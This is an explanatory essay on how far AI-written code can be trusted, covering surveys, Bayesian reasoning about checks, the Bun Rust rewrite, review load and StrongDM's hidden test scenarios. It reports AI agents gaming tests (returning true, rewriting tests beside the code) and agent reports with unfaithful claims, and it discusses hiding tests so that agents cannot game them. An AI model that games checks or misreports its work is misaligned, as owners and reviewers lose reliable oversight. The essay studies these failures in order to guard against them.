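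Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed over 1,100 developers. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that 96% didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. These figures probably overstate how many developers rely on code they distrust, because "fully" and "always" are strict words. A developer who trusts most of the code and checks nine changes out of ten would still be counted as not fully trusting it and not always checking it.

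Checking also takes time. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* reports that in a 2026 survey of 28,945 developers by the programming-tool maker JetBrains, 58% said they spend more time reviewing AI output and 42% more time correcting it. Among developers with one or two years of experience, 60% considered AI's solutions better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years. AI's solutions may in fact be better than a beginner's more often, so this gap doesn't show that beginners trust AI too much.

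### From a passed check to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a feature is correct after it passes a check. "Correct" here means that the owner would accept it with full knowledge of what it does. The rule needs three numbers:

- $p$, the probability that the feature is correct before anyone checks it
- $d$, the share of faulty versions that the check catches
- $f$, the share of correct versions that the check wrongly rejects

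The probability is then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

Take $p = 0.6$, $d = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$. Of 100 features, 60 are correct and 54 of these pass. The other 40 are faulty and 8 of these pass. So 54 of the 62 features that pass are correct:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.54}{0.62} \approx 0.87$$

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a shop's export, but they aren't unreasonable. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60% of the freelance tasks in SWE-CLAR after asking questions. GPT-5.6-sol's checks caught 82% of the violations in SpecGuardBench, although their false alarm rate was higher than the 10% assumed here.

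A failed check isn't conclusive either. Of the 38 features that fail, 6 are correct, so the check is wrong in about one failure in six.

The calculation so far assumes that the check is equally good at catching every kind of fault. Suppose instead that half the faults come from a misreading that the code and the tests share, and that the check catches none of those. All 20 misread features then pass, along with 4 of the other 20 faulty ones:

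$$\frac{0.54}{0.54 + 0.24} \approx 0.69$$

Better tests of the same kind would barely raise the probability that a passing feature is correct. Even if they caught every other fault and never rejected a correct feature, the 20 misread features would still pass along with the 60 correct ones, so the probability would be only 75%. Adding a second check that also misses the misread features raises it only from 69% to 70%, even if the two checks are otherwise independent.

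A weak check with a different blind spot can help much more. Suppose the owner opens a file from each feature that passed, catches 80% of the misreadings but no other faults, and rejects no correct features. That leaves 54 correct features, 4 misread ones and 4 with other faults, so the probability that a remaining feature is correct returns to 87%. This is why it helps to ask the owner which year's file should include Ana's New Year's Eve order.

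The same passed check also justifies less trust when a weaker agent wrote the feature. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 39% of the SWE-CLAR tasks. With 39% as the starting probability that a feature is correct, a feature that passes the original check has a 74% chance of being correct.

Small doubts add up when the owner orders several features. If ten independent features each have an 87% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are is

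$$0.87^{10} \approx 0.25$$

If each of ten features has a 69% chance of being right and faults are independent, the chance that all ten are right is between 2% and 3%. Real faults tend to cluster, which makes it more likely that all ten are right, but at 87% each, an average of 1.3 features out of ten will still be faulty.

### Work that brings its own check

Some work, such as translating an existing program, starts with much better evidence of what is correct. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser, was originally written in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated the program's 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, so his account isn't independent. But Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found the names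 of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which confirms that the company uses the new version in its own product.

The aim was to change as little behaviour as possible, so the old oracle still applied, as it does for a bug fix. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and could run on either version. On one Linux system there are 60,624 of them, with about 1.39 million assertions, each comparing a result with the expected one. Sumner merged the translation after every test passed on all platforms and he confirmed that the tests were really running. The tests also existed before the translation, so an agent that misread some Zig code couldn't have written the same mistake into them.

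Even so, the translation introduced 19 known regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line in Zig both registered a file for automatic reloading and checked the result. Rust leaves the equivalent line out of release builds, so those builds no longer registered the file. In another case, an agent left a placeholder number in the code, which reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

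The old behaviour was also sometimes too strict a standard. One test required an error for a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version failed the test because it used less memory and could read the file.

The export has no old version to compare it with. If the shop rewrites it in another language next year, a program can run both versions for every customer and compare the files. The comparison would catch a switch from New York time to UTC. But a rewrite that matches the original also repeats any mistakes in it, so the evidence that the rewrite is correct can't be better than the evidence for the original.

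AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* gives a more general account of why such work suits agents. Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but one can check a finished grid at a glance. His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, lists Wei's five conditions for easy verification, which the table applies to the two pieces of work.

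| Condition | Translating Bun | Building the export |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is correct | Mostly, because the old program and its tests settle it | Only where the owner has decided |
| A check takes seconds | Many tests do, though some take over a minute | The scenarios do, but the owner needs minutes to study a file |
| One can check many attempts at once | Yes, agents ran about 100 test files at a time | Yes for the scenarios, no for the owner |
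| The result closely tracks real quality | Closely, with 19 known exceptions | Loosely, since five scenarios leave many cases out |
| The check gives a graded score | Yes, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days | Hardly, with only five scenarios |

People can make a task easier to verify by preparing checks in advance, such as an answer key for a mathematics contest or a thorough test suite for a program. The five scenarios serve as an answer key for the export. But someone first had to learn from the owner that the export should leave out cancelled orders, so part of the difficulty has only moved from checking the code to writing the specification.

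Wei also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build, though anybody can tell whether it works by clicking around. A few clicks show that a photo appears on the page, but not that it is hidden from strangers. This kind of check misses any fault it doesn't trigger, which is a serious problem when the fault affects one customer in a thousand.

Wei also recognises that some tasks are about as hard to verify as to do. In his announcement of the essay, which the cryptocurrency site OKX reposted, he gives some data-processing scripts as an example. The export is partly such a task. The owner can count the six rows in Ana's file, but to confirm that a 3,000-row file has the right rows, somebody has to select the items from the database again by another route, which is much of the work of writing the export.

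### More changes than people can read

When a feature has no check of its own, the usual safeguard is review by another programmer. Agents produce changes faster than most companies can add reviewers. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

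The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. In their more cautious estimate, he and his colleagues attribute a factor of about 1.5 to the AI tools, because other things changed at the company in the same months. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

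| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, so 21% is a lower bound on careful reading.

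He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, though the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality when review has become more lenient or automatic. A better sign is how often developers later revert, or undo, a change. Reverts should become more common if worse code is getting through, but their share of all pull requests fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

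This is fair evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weak evidence that quality stayed the same, because a revert happens only if somebody notices the fault and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it:

$$\text{revert share} = \text{share faulty} \times \text{share noticed} \times \text{share undone}$$

If the share of faulty changes doubled and the share of faults that people noticed halved, the revert share would stay the same. It is quite possible that people notice a smaller share of faults when fewer of them read the code. A time-zone mistake in the export might go unnoticed until customers do their taxes, and the developer would then probably correct the line rather than revert the feature.

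The raw counts are also less reassuring. By April 2026, reverts per developer had risen to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier number and bug fixes to 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repair old faults or new ones. They acknowledge that these measures don't capture undiscovered defects, service failures or code that is getting harder to maintain.

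Open-source projects show a milder version of this decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Another person reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat AI's code. The review rate was below 30% for contributors the study calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. Their rate was only about 50% before agents came into use, which suggests that some of them were never closely reviewed.

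Developers disagree about what to do when there are too few readers. Their proposals are easier to judge when applied to two examples, the export and a change to payments. In the payments change, the owner asks an agent to make the checkout try again when a payment times out. As in the example by Liu and colleagues, most timed-out payments have gone through, so a simple retry usually charges the customer twice.

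### Reading every change

The best argument for reading everything is that a person makes different mistakes from a model. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that testing is useful because the tester's assumptions differ from the author's, and that they differ less when one model does both jobs. In the calculation above, it helped for the owner to look at a file for the same reason. Readers also notice things that no test covers, which is partly why maintainers in METR's study would have refused about half of the patches that passed. The agent's own report can't replace reading, since over a third of the reports that Yang and colleagues examined contained an unfaithful claim.

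Stanford Law School also argues that when software fails, the law tends to assume that somebody looked at the work, and the company needs people who understand the code well enough to repair it. If nobody reads the code for years, the company may no longer have such people.

But requiring someone to read everything doesn't give reviewers the time to do it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load doubled, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. Such a rule may then be worse than leaving some code openly unreviewed, because later readers see a human approval and assume that somebody checked.

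The rule is practical for the export. The change may be a hundred lines, and a programmer could read it against the five requirements in half an hour. They would probably notice if nothing restricted the rows to one customer, but they might miss a time zone error because `order.created_at.year` looks normal.

The payment change is even shorter and clearly worth reading. But the code may be a tidy loop that retries a failed payment three times and looks correct. A reader who hasn't worked with payment systems would probably approve it, while one who has would ask what happens if the first attempt succeeded and only the response was lost. Requiring only that a person read the code is therefore too weak a rule for payments, and the shop should name a reviewer who knows how its payment provider behaves.

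### Reading in proportion to risk

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, set targets for how much and how thoroughly people review, and keep track of the code that nobody reads any more. They haven't tested this policy, but the case for it is simple. Let $q$ be the probability that a fault remains after the automatic checks, $r$ the share of such faults that a reader would find, $L$ the cost of a fault that reaches customers and $c$ the cost of reading. Reading is worthwhile when

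$$q \times r \times L > c$$

Suppose a feature has an 87% chance of being correct, and an hour spent reading the code costs $80 and finds half of the remaining faults. Reading pays for itself if a fault would cost the team more than about $1,230. If the true chance is only 69% because the tests and the code are based on the same misreading of the specification, the threshold drops to about $520. These figures are again illustrative, but they show that a team that overestimates how much its tests catch will also spend too little time reading the code.

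Some mistakes in a feature can do much more harm than others. In the export, a misplaced column means an e-mail or two for the shop, while a file with another customer's purchases could cost it far more than $1,230. A programmer could therefore read `select_rows` and `belongs`, perhaps a dozen lines, and rely on the tests for the download button. If the shop has proved that no file contains another customer's items, even the customer filter needs less attention.

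The payment change is above any sensible threshold. A fault would charge many customers twice within hours, and the shop would have to find and refund each one. Line count is a bad guide here because the payment change is shorter than the export but more dangerous.

The policy depends on somebody classifying a change's risk correctly before anyone has read it. An agent shouldn't classify its own work, because it may describe a change to payments as a small reliability fix. It is safer to classify a change by what its code can affect. A command can flag every change to files that handle payments, customer data or passwords and require human review. It will miss some indirect effects, such as a change to a shared date function that the export also uses. Reading a random sample of the changes that skipped review would give the shop some idea of how often this happens.

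### Replacing reading with hidden scenarios

StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to business systems, went furthest in the other direction. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), written by the company's chief technology officer, describes its three-person AI team, which started in July 2025. The team's two rules are that people must not write code and must not review it.

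Ordinary tests weren't enough for this. The agents soon took shortcuts such as `return true`, which satisfies a narrow test without doing the work. An agent can also rewrite a test that is stored next to the code. The team therefore made three changes:

- *Hidden scenarios.* The team often keeps its scenarios, which describe how a user works with the product from beginning to end, outside the code that the agents work on. McCarthy compares them to the data that researchers hold back when they train a model.
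- *A satisfaction score.* A language model judges the runs. The score is the share of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.
- *Digital twins.* Agents built working imitations of outside services such as Slack, Jira and Google Drive, so that the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real services.

The strongest argument for this is that it puts human effort where machines are weakest. According to StrongDM, people still define what the system should do and which scenarios it must handle. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing department, which is expensive but very effective. Results from ImpossibleBench independently support one part of the idea, as hiding the tests almost eliminated solutions that passed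 by violating the specification.

McCarthy gives no figures on how many faults reached customers, so the practice shows that a team can work this way but not how well it works. The practice is also expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on models, and Willison says he would find the approach far less interesting if it adds $20,000 a month per person.

Stanford Law School objects that the judging is circular, because the same kind of technology writes the code and decides whether it works. The objection is fair for the satisfaction score, but it applies less to a scenario whose expected result a person wrote, such as the six rows in Ana's file, because a program can count rows without judgment. Hiding a scenario from the agent doesn't correct a mistake that the scenario shares with the specification. Scenarios also become less secret with use, because each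 time an agent finds out that it failed one and tries again, it learns something about the scenario's contents.

An average can also hide the worst failures. If 990 of 1,000 exports are right and ten contain another customer's orders, the satisfaction score is 99%, but the shop still can't release the feature. Some failures need a separate rule under which one case is enough to reject the work.

Hidden scenarios otherwise suit the export well. They take little effort, the result is a file, and the agent can build the feature from the five lines without seeing the scenarios. The shop could add customers with refunds, with thousands of orders, or with purchases on New Year's Eve in several years. These scenarios and the owner's look at a real file might reasonably replace most of the code reading, except for the few lines that determine whose orders a customer gets.

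Payments are harder. Suppose 1,000 hidden payment scenarios all succeed. If they are a random sample of what real customers do, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failure would be

$$0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

A shop with 20,000 payments a month could still have 60 bad ones. More scenarios would lower this limit, but they wouldn't fix a digital twin that behaves differently from the real payment provider. Willison reports that to build the twins, the StrongDM team gave agents each service's public documentation and used its popular client libraries as a target. If the documentation doesn't mention that a timed-out payment may have gone through, the twin will probably treat it as failed. A retry will then work in every scenario but charge real customers twice if the first payment went through.

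The shop can test that one assumption without a twin. A programmer could make a few small payments with the shop's own card, cut the connection before each response arrives, and check the provider's records to see whether the money moved.
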